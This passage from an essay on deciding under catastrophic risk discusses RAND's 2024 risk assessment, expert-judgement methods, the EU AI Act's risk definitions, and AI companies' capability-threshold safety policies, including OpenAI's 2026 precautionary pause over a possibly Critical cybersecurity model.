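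Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh add that once a technology is available, doing nothing is also a decision with lasting consequences. Not using geoengineering is a realistic default. They expect commercial pressure to make non-use much harder for technologies such as artificial intelligence, where they would look for chances to steer development instead. Reversibility also helps less with dangerous knowledge than with dangerous equipment, because nobody can recall a published recipe the way a manufacturer can recall a machine.

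### A government assessment that avoids a common number

A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic risk over the next 30 years, and the research organisation RAND carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) covered artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They decided not to make probabilities their main result.

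One reason was that the evidence for several of the dangers is too thin for them to trust a probability from any source. Another was that the dangers arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal". They still gave figures where they had a physical record, putting the chance of a supereruption at about 1 in 15,000 a year and expecting an asteroid large enough to cause global devastation to hit about once in 10 million years. For nuclear war this century, they found published estimates ranging from negligible to more than 80 per cent. They called the likelihood of a catastrophe involving AI "deeply uncertain".

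For each danger they described how a catastrophe might unfold, how well scientists understand each step, and where someone could intervene. They also kept confidence separate from probability. Low confidence in the estimated chance that a disaster would lead to extinction, for example, means that the estimate could easily change, not that extinction is unlikely. They recommended ordinary emergency plans where the evidence is good and research where it could reduce the uncertainty. Where uncertainty will remain regardless, they advised planners to test their strategies against many different scenarios. This is close to robust decision making, and Lempert was on the team.

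The approach avoids giving an opinion about AI the same weight as a geological record. But a government with a limited budget still has to divide it among the six dangers, and officials can't work out how much to spend on each from a description of how it might unfold. If they have no probabilities to compare, they will probably assume some without stating them.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) also found no single best method when they compared ways of quantifying existential risk, but they want researchers to use structured expert judgement more. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Willis and colleagues expect such methods to be inadequate for very new or poorly understood risks. The 2022 forecasting tournament offers some support for this view, since months of argument changed few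 participants' minds about AI. Even so, the tournament showed where participants disagreed, which can help an official who doesn't trust the final number.

Willis and colleagues also leave a gap in their treatment of AI. They list several ways to prevent or limit an AI catastrophe, including keeping the ability to modify a system or return to an earlier version. Under response and recovery they write "not applicable", because the ways such a catastrophe might happen are so uncertain. Yet they also say that AI could make nuclear war and pandemics worse, and for both they recommend preparations such as food stockpiles, medical supplies and faster development of treatments. Those preparations would be just as useful if AI had contributed to the disaster.

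### Probability in law and capability in practice

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but officials rarely have to calculate either for a particular system. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants and assessing people's credit, and most systems built for those uses fall under stricter rules. It also presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. A developer can count operations before the model harms anyone, but the count is only a rough sign of what the model can do and doesn't measure how likely people are to misuse it.

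Many of the stricter rules are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. Legislators did not need a forecast for these bans because they already know the harm.

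AI companies have mostly written their safety policies around capability thresholds. A company describes an ability it would consider dangerous, tests each new model for it, and adds safeguards if the model has it. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards before release for "High" capabilities, and also during development for "Critical" ones. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish the thresholds they use, and New York's law on advanced AI takes effect in January 2027.

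To set a threshold, a company still has to judge that a given ability could plausibly lead to severe harm that people couldn't easily repair. But it makes that judgement once, when it writes the policy. After that, its staff can test what a model can do instead of having to establish how likely a disaster is, which they can't test.

In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, an unreleased model, before its tests had settled whether the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity risk. On 7 August it said that it "cannot rule out" this and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger security controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. According to OpenAI's own account in *Path to Astra*, it had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, and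 it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began a limited release of a version that refuses advanced requests for help with hacking.

OpenAI acted on the possibility that its model was Critical, much like Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which bases decisions on the worst case consistent with the evidence. A false alarm would have lost the company some weeks of work, but carrying on as before with a Critical model might have led to a far larger loss. The alarm proved correct within 25 days, but a single case can't show how often such alarms would be false.

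Sunstein's objection is weaker here than against precaution in general. Nobody can rule out that a new model will cause some disaster, so a company that paused for every possible disaster would never resume. OpenAI could use "cannot rule out" as a trigger because it had named one capability in advance and had tests that could later confirm or exclude it. The same rule would be useless for a danger nobody had thought of.

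For a threshold to protect people, the company must also follow its own policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic can still measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.
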